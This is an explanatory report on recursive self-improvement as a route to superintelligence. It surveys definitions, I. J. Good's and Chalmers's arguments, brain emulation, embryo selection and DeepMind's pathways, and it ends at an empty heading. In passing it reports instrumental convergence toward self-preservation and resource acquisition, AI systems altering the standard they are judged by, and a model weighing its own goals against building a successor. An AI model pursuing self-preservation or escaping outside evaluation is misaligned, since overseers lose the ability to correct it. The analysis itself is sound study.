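# Recursive self-improvement as a route to superintelligence

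## What recursive self-improvement and superintelligence mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves its own design or builds a more capable successor, and the improved system is then better at making the next improvement. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many researchers think recursive self-improvement would produce a superintelligence if it ran for long enough. They call the rapid, accelerating rise in capability along the way an "intelligence explosion". AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next models. Whether that counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition, and definitions differ considerably.

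### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. Bostrom's earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, set a similar standard: a superintelligence would have to be much smarter than the most gifted people at almost everything, from social skills to scientific creativity and wisdom. The essay's definition did not specify what a superintelligence would be made of.

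*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives a stricter definition of superintelligence. It uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large organisations of human experts on virtually all tasks. As a test, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts' technology is limited because a group with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem. On this account, one superintelligence may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

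A system that outclassed every individual scientist but not a whole research field would arguably meet Bostrom's definition and fail DeepMind's. Both definitions require breadth, so excellence in one area is not enough. AI agents have produced a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, one of the recent results Genewein and colleagues mention, but a mathematical result like this does not show breadth. Below, "superintelligence" is used in Bostrom's sense unless DeepMind's is named.

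### Editing oneself and building a successor

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a first AI creating a second, which creates a third, and so on. Each is better than the last at intellectual work in general, and therefore at AI research and development: the ideas, code, experiments, data and training runs that go into making better AI.

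The chain is recursive only if the ability to improve passes from each step to the next. A language model that rereads its draft and corrects a mistake has improved that answer but is no better at producing the next one. In 2015 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew up a scale of self-improvement, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts. At the bottom is software that alters its own code without getting better at anything, such as a computer virus that keeps changing form. "Weak" self-improvement, such as automated search for better neural-network designs, optimises something within a fixed procedure and runs into diminishing returns. "Strong" self-improvement also improves the procedure for making improvements, so each round can make the next more effective.

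A system can edit itself in place, or it can build a successor, a new system that it designs or trains. The forum discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* illustrates the difference with OpenAI's models. It calls GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch the "easy" kind, and GPT-5 turning itself into something with a different architecture, while keeping all its memories and goals, the "hard" kind. The original poster suspects that neural networks cannot do the hard kind at all. One commenter could not see how making a new version of oneself differs from making a successor. The commenter has a point about present systems, because a model cannot rewrite its billions of numerical settings line by line, as a programmer rewrites code. Changing them takes more training, and a company would ordinarily release the result as a new model.

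The same post argues that the difference matters for safety. A model that trains a successor risks creating one that does not share its goals, so it might prefer to cooperate with humans in slowing things down, whereas a model that modifies itself runs no such risk. The claim about self-modification holds only if we assume that a system's goals survive a change to its own architecture, which nothing guarantees.

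Neither kind requires a machine working alone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement by a whole research system, which includes the models, the process that tests, trains and deploys their successors, and any human researchers still involved.

The related term "intelligence amplification" has two meanings. Some writers use it for enhancing human minds through drugs, gene therapy or brain–computer interfaces. Others use it for an AI system's ability to raise its own intelligence, chiefly through AI programming. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses this second sense when it lists intelligence amplification among the "superpowers" that a superintelligent system might have. The rest of this report also uses the second sense, and recursive self-improvement is the repeated use of this ability.

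### What there is to improve

The core of a present-day AI system is a neural network. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring method grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

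Training code governs both stages, and better code gets more out of the same hardware. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation is needed to reach a given level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, and they cite an estimate of sixfold a year for recent models. AI has contributed to algorithmic efficiency for some time. Ord points to a 2016 project in which AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. He also cites a more efficient method that AI designed in 2022 for multiplying matrices, the basic operation of these networks.

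Existing models can also improve the training data for the next models by selecting or writing material. Genewein and colleagues think this loop is "plausibly already happening" through models that work through a problem at length before answering.

The scaffold, also called the harness, is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, identifies the scaffold as the place where an AI system most concretely rewrites itself, because it consists of readable text and code that the system can edit. The survey also notes that a revised answer is gone when the task ends, whereas changes to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely.

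According to Genewein and colleagues, hardware improvements have raised computing power per dollar by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, and AI already helps to optimise chip circuits. Combined with threefold annual gains from algorithms and growth in spending of about 2.5 times a year, this gives roughly a tenfold annual increase in what they call effective compute. AI research can directly improve hardware and algorithms, but it doesn't directly increase spending.

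These parts also change at very different speeds. An edit to a scaffold can take effect within minutes, a large training run takes weeks or months, and a new chip takes years to get from design to data centre. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time the loop takes to get from one improved system to the next.

A self-improving system also needs an way to judge whether a change was an improvement, such as a set of software tests, a proof checker, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues call this the evaluator. When it stays fixed and outside the system, they call the process "bounded self-refinement", and improvement tends to level off. When a system can also alter the standard by which it judges itself, the process becomes open-ended, and there is no longer an outside check on whether its changes are improvements.

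### Degrees of automation

Chen and colleagues grade automation by who validates each improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, tests or another automatic signal guide the process, while people audit the outcome and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers they surveyed fall in the middle grade. But the survey can't include work that companies choose not to publish, so it may well miss the most automated work.

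*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes in dated stages how AI has taken on more of the company's coding. In this account, staff wrote all the code by hand until 2023. Chatbots then supplied short snippets, which people copied across. From 2025 coding agents edited whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. The last stage, "closing the loop", is dated "20XX?". In the company's view, humans are left mostly with research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

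While people still direct the work, the natural measure of AI's contribution is uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output. Uplift becomes less informative as people do less of the work. In April 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, proposed milestones based on what would happen if either the humans or the AI systems were removed. The economist Tom Cunningham reproduces them in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). A field reaches "adequacy" when AI systems could just barely keep it going without any humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would speed progress up. In AI research, parity could arrive while humans were still doing essential work. The loop could close at adequacy, but progress could then be far slower than it was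 with the mixed team of humans and AI systems.

Because self-improvement comes in degrees, two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun. A participant in the forum discussion observed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes most of the code that goes into improving Claude Code, which some people regard as an early, partial form of recursive self-improvement. Ord's deliberately inclusive definition would count it, as would the one on programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026). Anthropic reserves the term for full autonomy and writes "We are not there yet". In a newsletter published the same month, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic document, distinguishes a "maximalist" version of recursive self-improvement from a "prosaic" one.

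| Who uses the term | What has to happen | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI contributes to AI research, even if humans do almost all the work | Yes |
| Willison | AI systems help train their successors | Yes |
| Clark, "prosaic" | AI laboratories become more productive at a compounding rate | Depends on how one measures their productivity |
| Clark, "maximalist", and Anthropic | An AI system designs its successor autonomously | Not as of June 2026 |

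The step from the top of this table to the middle is larger than it looks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that more AI participation does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop, because improving one component need not improve the system's ability to do research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines "operational closure" as the fraction of the potential gain that remains after testing, training and deployment and results in faster research. This measure of feedback strength is separate from the degree of automation. A highly autonomous set-up scores low if its results keep failing evaluation, and a team with many people in it can score high if it checks and absorbs the AI's contributions efficiently.

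### Where the terms come from

The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, and reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, it "could design even better machines". In a note reproduced in the blog post *Good 1964*, Good traced the paper's text to talks given in October 1962 and January 1963.

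Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) listed a machine that "could usefully work on the problem of self-improvement" among the field's milestones. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had already tried and failed to make their General Problem Solver improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, though successful in other areas, could not devise good rules of thumb for itself. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff calculated that it would halve in two if artificial computer scientists came to match human ones in number. His equations reached infinity after a finite number of years. He took this as a sign that they would break down before then, and instead predicted a hundredfold growth in scientific capacity.

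The current vocabulary owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" for an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) develops the idea at greater length, and its default scenario is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent through "recursive self-enhancement". Ord credits Yudkowsky's 2001 writing for the term "recursive self-improvement", and the exact phrase appears in a 2007 book chapter by Yudkowsky. Bostrom's 2014 book brought it to a wider public. Bostrom's version starts with an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, which could be either a separate successor or the same program with its code edited.

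Cunningham, who collected definitions from Good to mid-2026, found that most terms coined in this literature were never used again. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that lasted. It spread widely on social media after Anthropic's June 2026 document, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and OpenAI adopted it too. Willison noticed two OpenAI pieces on the subject on one day, one of which used the abbreviation without spelling it out.

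## The routes to superintelligence compared

Self-improving AI is one of several possible routes to superintelligence. Bostrom's 2014 book describes five. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of part of the book, lists them as artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. All but the first start from the human brain. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind described four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. Because they assumed that human-level AI already exists, nearly all of their pathways lie within Bostrom's first route.

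### Artificial intelligence

In 2014, when it was far from clear how anyone would build a human-level AI, Bostrom sketched some options in an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Programmers might borrow the brain's basic principles while ignoring most of its biology, an approach he called "neuromorphic AI". They might derive a design mathematically from first principles. Or they might rely on sheer computing power, for instance by using genetic algorithms, which produce programs through random variation and selection. He preferred the mathematical option because its builders would have to understand what they were building.

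The neural networks that companies have built owe more to the other two, since they are loosely inspired by the brain and get most of their ability from enormous amounts of computation and data. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have recently translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks. They also mention that AI systems have found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs.

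Software has some advantages over brains that grow with computing power. Anyone with enough hardware can copy an AI system exactly, including its memories, and can pause it, speed it up or run thousands of copies at once. Identical copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of the computation for a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold every year. If it kept falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. But there is less than a decade of data on the part of this trend that comes from better software.

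### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into software. In Bostrom's description, technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the neurons and their connections. A supercomputer would then run the resulting network, using a mathematical model of each type of neuron.

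*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes brain emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the brain's outputs, whereas an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer, but if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a memory. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there was none.

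A memo on the LessWrong forum, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, splits the problem into scanning the brain and turning the scan into a working emulation. Scanning has advanced a long way. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, that of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many.

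The cost of reconstructing neurons has also fallen. Reconstruction cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* and about $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects roughly $1 by 2030. A human brain would cost $8.6 trillion at the zebrafish price and $86 billion at $1 per neuron. But the zebrafish price may not carry over to mammals, whose neurons are large and have complicated shapes. People still have to correct the software's tracing errors by hand, which takes far longer for such neurons.

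The mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, is the obvious next test. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping it would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now thinks it could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. His estimate relies on a technique that swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI proofreading.

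Turning the scan into a working emulation is harder. A wiring map comes from dead tissue and doesn't show how the neurons behave. Researchers need recordings from a living brain to learn that, and no method has yet captured every electrical pulse from more than 90 per cent of any organism's neurons at once. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half of the roughly 300 neurons in *C. elegans* and last a few minutes.

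Computing power is a smaller obstacle to emulating a brain than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of natural speed, using a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation was more a test of the hardware than a model of anyone's brain, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, perhaps a fifth or a tenth of the real number.

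Bostrom wrote in 2014 that emulation would require very sophisticated technologies but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough". The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues makes this look doubtful. They consider it an open question which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and they describe inferring a neuron's function from its structure as an unsolved problem. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Schons expects the first human emulation within a few decades, but not a few years.

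If whole brain emulation did work, the result would be software, so a company that had emulated a good AI researcher could make a thousand copies, run them faster than real time and put them to work on AI. This would lead directly to recursive self-improvement.

### Enhancing human brains

Better nutrition produces modest gains in intelligence. Bostrom saw much more potential in genetics, according to *SRG 4*, the reading group's summary of the rest of his chapter. He thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

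Embryo selection is the simplest of these technologies. A couple undergoing in vitro fertilisation produces several embryos, a laboratory reads the DNA of each and predicts its IQ, and a doctor implants the embryo with the highest prediction. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman analysed the idea in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They simulated 10 million couples, and the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports that choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 IQ points over choosing at random.

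To get this number, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). Each additional embryo adds less. The best of a hundred is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so ten times as many embryos would add only about seven points.

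All this assumes that the laboratory can predict IQ from DNA perfectly. The gain is proportional to the correlation between the predicted and true values, so an imperfect predictor reduces it. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit for the best of ten embryos at 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at about 6 points, even with the best predictor that the usual kind of genetic study could provide, and describes existing predictors as much less accurate. Gains of this size might matter a good deal to a family or, over time, to a country, but they wouldn't produce a superintelligence.

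Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, but thought iterated embryo selection could do far more. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat. Each round would take perhaps six months instead of a human generation. In theory, a few years of this could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making the sperm and eggs.

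Biologically enhanced children would still have to grow up. A child conceived in 2026 would start a research career around 2050, and no laboratory technique shortens that. One commenter on *SRG 4* applied I. J. Good's argument about ultraintelligent machines to people, saying that an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, who could do the same. Another replied that such a person still couldn't become an expert in every field at once, because study takes time. Biological enhancement does have its own feedback loop, but each cycle takes at least twenty years.

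Brain–computer interfaces would avoid the wait by enhancing adults. Electrodes in or on the brain would link it to a computer and might give the user perfect recall or instant arithmetic. Bostrom doubted that this would lead to superintelligence. Implants carry serious health risks, and the eyes and ears already get information into the brain in a way that is hard to improve on. The brain's processing is probably a tighter limit than its input. People also could not download ideas directly from one another, because every brain represents concepts in its own way. *SRG 4* lists only medical uses: relieving Parkinson's disease, letting locked-in patients communicate, and controlling robot arms.

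Some readers thought Bostrom had dismissed brain–computer interfaces too quickly. In the comments on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book, one reader argued that a hybrid of brain and machine would have the best features of both. The reader cited chess, where a competent player with a laptop could beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers. That example no longer holds, since a human partner now adds little to a top chess program. Another commenter objected that the biological half of a hybrid is poor at improving itself. The first reader largely accepted this and expected the machine half to eventually do most of the thinking, which would make brain–computer interfaces a stage on the way to AI.

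### Organisations

Large groups of people already do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner. Bostrom thought that a sufficiently well-connected group might become superintelligent, and he named the internet as a candidate. Organisations get more capable when they communicate better, reward the right behaviour, cut bureaucratic failures and find better ways of pooling what their members know. *SRG 4* lists writing, printing and currency among the innovations that made organisations smarter. Those took centuries to spread. Recent innovations spread faster, but the people adopting them still read and talk at the same speed.

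Commenters on *SRG 4* disagreed about how intelligent organisations could become. One thought that they probably can't become much more intelligent than they already are. Another answered that a team of humans with ever better AI has no upper limit. A third pointed out that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. Whether it comes from the AI or the organisation affects how the route is classified, but not I. J. Good's argument. By 2026 it is hard to find an ambitious plan for smarter organisations that doesn't involve AI. Under DeepMind's strict definition, a superintelligence has to outperform large groups of human experts, so a purely human organisation could never qualify.

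### DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents, and recursive improvement. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) claims that the literature converges on these four and cites Bostrom's 2014 book among its sources. That overstates the agreement, since Bostrom's list of routes is quite different.

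Scaling means using more computation, larger models and more data. It is the only one of the four pathways with a record that forecasters can extrapolate, because performance has risen fairly predictably with all three. Genewein and colleagues think a few more orders of magnitude of scaling should be possible in the next few years. However, developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade, and would then depend more on data from simulations, AI agents' own experience and other models.

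Computation alone doesn't guarantee intelligence. Brute-force search fails even in chess, where progress came from programs that searched more selectively. But scaling could produce a superintelligence without making any single model smarter, if it supplied enough fast human-level copies to collectively amount to one. Genewein and colleagues therefore see the central question as whether the supply of chips, energy and money can keep growing long enough.

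A new paradigm here means a sharp break with current methods, such as a new architecture or hardware that works more like biological neurons. It doesn't include extensions like longer memory or continued learning after release, which many researchers are already working on. Nobody can forecast such a break, but one proposed reason it might be necessary is the "abstraction barrier": current models learn mostly from concepts that humans have already formed. Suppose a developer trained a modern model on just as much text, but included only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. If that is right, today's models may be equally unable to invent the concepts that future science needs. This is only a thought experiment, and recent mathematical results show that models can go well beyond what humans have proved. But the models obtained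 those results largely with concepts that mathematicians already had.

The third pathway is close to Bostrom's networks and organisations, with AI agents in place of people. Agents might form a fully automated company or trade with one another in a market where prices direct their work. Human organisations need layers of management because people can take in only so much information, whereas an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. An AI organisation could also expand quickly. Genewein and colleagues think a developer could run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computing power from other jobs, or within weeks by installing new hardware. It is uncertain whether such a group would be much smarter than its members, because human groups benefit from diversity as well as numbers, and a thousand copies of one model may all miss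 the same thing.

Recursive improvement is the fourth pathway, and Genewein and colleagues divide it into three mechanisms by analogy with human evolution. The "genetic" mechanism improves the code and hardware plans for the next system. For example, AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, has improved the design of chip circuits. Human genes change slowly, whereas an AI system can rewrite its code at any time, so this mechanism could matter far more for AI than it has for people in recent history.

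The "memetic" mechanism works through better data, as human culture does through textbooks and tools. A system produces a proof, a program or a worked solution, and later systems learn from it or look it up instead of repeating the effort. AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its design stayed fixed throughout, but it improved because each version learned from the games of the one before.

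The "cooperative" mechanism works through a better division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, and the group can use what it saves to add members and specialise further. Genewein and colleagues give the example of Einstein, who could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, whatever books he had. An AI laboratory might do something similar by giving routine tests to small, cheap models and spending the savings on more research agents. This mechanism has less evidence behind it than the other two. Today's "specialist" agents are often the same general model with different instructions, and most of their gains come from working in parallel.

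All three mechanisms depend on a good evaluator. A chess game has a winner, and a program's speed can be timed, but general intelligence has no comparable measure, especially above the human level. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible reasons recursive improvement might stall.

### Drexler's AI services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argued that recursive improvement doesn't require an AI system that works on itself. AI developers propose new architectures, write training code, prepare data, run tests and compare results. These are separate tasks, and a company can automate them one at a time with what Drexler called AI services. Each service does a limited job with limited time and resources, then stops.

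Some of these services help to develop other services. A better code-writing service speeds up work on the next testing service, for example, and better tests help to produce a better code writer. This completes a feedback loop that runs through the whole development process rather than any one system. People can still decide which services to build and release. Taken far enough, the process would yield superhuman services for practically every task, including developing new services. Society would then have the abilities of a superintelligence without a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

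AI development in 2026 partly fits Drexler's account, since many tools, models and people share the work of improving a model. Genewein and colleagues cite Drexler for the idea that collectives of agents could grow out of a market for AI services. But Drexler expected a wide range of specialised services, and companies have mostly built general-purpose models that write code, run experiments and analyse results. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer general-purpose agents, because users don't have to specify every hand-off between services. Drexler's argument shows that developers could automate AI research without a self-improving agent, but it gives less reason to expect that they will.

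### How the routes combine

The table below lists Bostrom's routes, with DeepMind's pathways replacing his single entry for AI. The cycle times are rough, and for the human routes a cycle is one round of improvement in people or institutions.

| Route | Time for one cycle | Main bottleneck | Does it feed into recursive self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI | Weeks or months for a training run, years for new chips | Data, chips, energy and money | Yes, by supplying computation for AI research |
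| New AI paradigms | Unpredictable | Finding the idea | Yes, if the new systems are better researchers |
| Collectives of AI agents | Hours to weeks to add more agents | Coordination, and too little diversity | Yes, by doing AI research as a team |
| Recursive improvement | Minutes for a scaffold, months for a new model | Judging whether a change is an improvement | It is the loop itself |
| Whole brain emulation | About five years to map one mouse brain, on Schons's estimate | Data on how living neurons behave | Yes, once emulated researchers exist |
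| Biological enhancement | At least 20 years | Predicting IQ from DNA, making sperm and eggs, and waiting for children to grow up | Indirectly, through smarter human researchers |
| Brain–computer interfaces | Years for each new device | Surgical risk and the brain's own limits | Weakly, through faster human researchers |
| Human organisations | Years to decades | Slow communication and poor incentives | Indirectly, through better-run research |

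These routes can be pursued together. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on all four AI pathways at once, with gains on one adding to gains on the others. For instance, more computing power lets a company run more research agents, which may find ways to train the next model with less computation. The pathways can also partly replace one another. If scaling reached a limit, companies would have more reason to look for a new paradigm.

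Progress on the human routes would also help the AI ones. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* draws arrows from biological enhancement and organisations to both AI and brain emulation, because smarter people and better institutions would speed up research on either. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom said that enhancing humans would "hasten the day when machines overtake us". He still favoured enhancing humans first, because he wanted more competent people in charge when that happened. He also expected that attempts at emulation would lead to neuromorphic AI before they produced a working copy of a brain.

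AI now also helps brain emulation. Google's neuron-tracing program PATHFINDER, which Schons counts among the breakthroughs behind his lower cost estimate for the mouse, is an AI system. Better AI could bring emulation sooner, but AI might also reach superintelligence first, without any contribution from emulation.

Bostrom took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one of them would eventually succeed. A commenter on *SRG 4* objected that there aren't really many routes and that they aren't independent. The commenter thought that only AI and brain emulation had a realistic chance of going far beyond present intelligence, and wasn't sure even of those. The point about independence is a good one, because scaling, collectives of agents and brain emulation all need large numbers of advanced chips, and a lasting shortage would slow all of them.

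## The argument that self-improvement is the most important route

Many writers expect recursive self-improvement to take AI most of the way to superintelligence, whichever route gets it started. They start from I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines. Even if sound, that argument shows only that an intelligence explosion could happen. To argue that this route matters more than the others, they also point to the practical advantages of software and to what a capable AI system would have reason to do.

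### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for the reasoning. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Each new machine would in turn be a better designer than the one before.
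5. So machine intelligence would rise explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Step 1 is his definition and step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so a critic who accepts that someone could build such a machine has little to dispute before step 4. Ord points out that Good left step 4 implicit, even though the argument depends mostly on it. A successor might be more intelligent than its designer but only slightly better at design, or the design problem might get harder faster than the designers get better. Each machine would then still improve on the last, but the gains would shrink and intelligence would level off.

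Step 3 has a smaller gap. Good compared his machine with individual humans, but it takes thousands of people to design a modern AI system, using tools and knowledge that others built up over decades. A machine could be a better designer than any one of them and still be worse than all of them together. A company could close this gap by running many copies of the machine, but then the argument depends on copying as well as on intelligence.

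### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt the argument so that opponents would have to say which premise they rejected. He distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

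1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each statement includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers's claim is therefore much weaker than Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

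Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction isn't, and neither is brain emulation, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

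The third premise is Good's explosion. Chalmers imagines a chain of systems in which each creates a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed ratio. Each step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes this as the "most crucial assumption" in the argument. It matters because intelligence may level off if the gains shrink. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, even an endless series of generations adds only about 21 per cent in total.

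Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, and only for some type of AI system that we can build. His evidence for it is thin. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and observes that a fairly small difference in design ability produced a very large difference in results, a computer instead of nothing. The philosopher Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

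Both criticisms seem right. The premise got surprisingly little attention at first. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 contributions to a symposium on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

Chalmers gives a more general form of the argument that does not use the word "intelligence". It starts from an ability that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with even more of it. For example, if humans can build a better programmer than themselves, and that programmer can build a better one still, programming ability will explode. Other abilities will rise with it only if they are correlated with programming, or if a good enough programmer can write systems that have them. In this version, a system below human level at most things could also start the chain, as long as it was good at improving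 AI.

### Why this route rather than another

Good and Chalmers give reasons to think self-improvement would work. The reasons for ranking it above the other routes are mostly speed and numbers. Each round of improvement takes much less time in software than in biology, and a company can copy a capable AI researcher but not a human one.

Faster computers might shorten the cycle further. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers. Once AI systems do the designing, each doubling makes the designers think twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on. The infinite series would finish in four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, because machines could get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse.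 The four-year figure shouldn't be taken literally, since faster thinking doesn't speed up the construction of a chip factory, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete.

Another reason is that the other routes tend to lead to self-improving AI. Chalmers thinks that large groups of fast emulated brains could find an extendible method much sooner than we would. He expects enhanced human brains to be at best the first stage of an explosion. Neurons are slow, and the brain's structure probably limits how much anyone can add to it, so enhanced people would eventually do better to design new machines. The reverse is much less likely, because an AI system that can already improve AI can do so without cleverer humans.

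The last reason, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave in 2008, is that an AI system with almost any goal would have a motive to improve itself, because a more capable system is more likely to achieve its goal. Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the "instrumental convergence" thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims are useful for nearly every final goal. His list includes cognitive enhancement, self-preservation and getting resources. More intelligence would help a system cure a disease or win at chess, even if the system did not value intelligence for its own sake.

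A system able to create a more intelligent successor might choose not to. The successor may not share its maker's goals, and Chalmers allows that AI+ systems might be intelligent enough to see that creating one is against their interests. He thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines may decide against it. But self-improvement doesn't depend on what the AI system wants as long as people want it. When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first.

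### Bostrom's six capabilities

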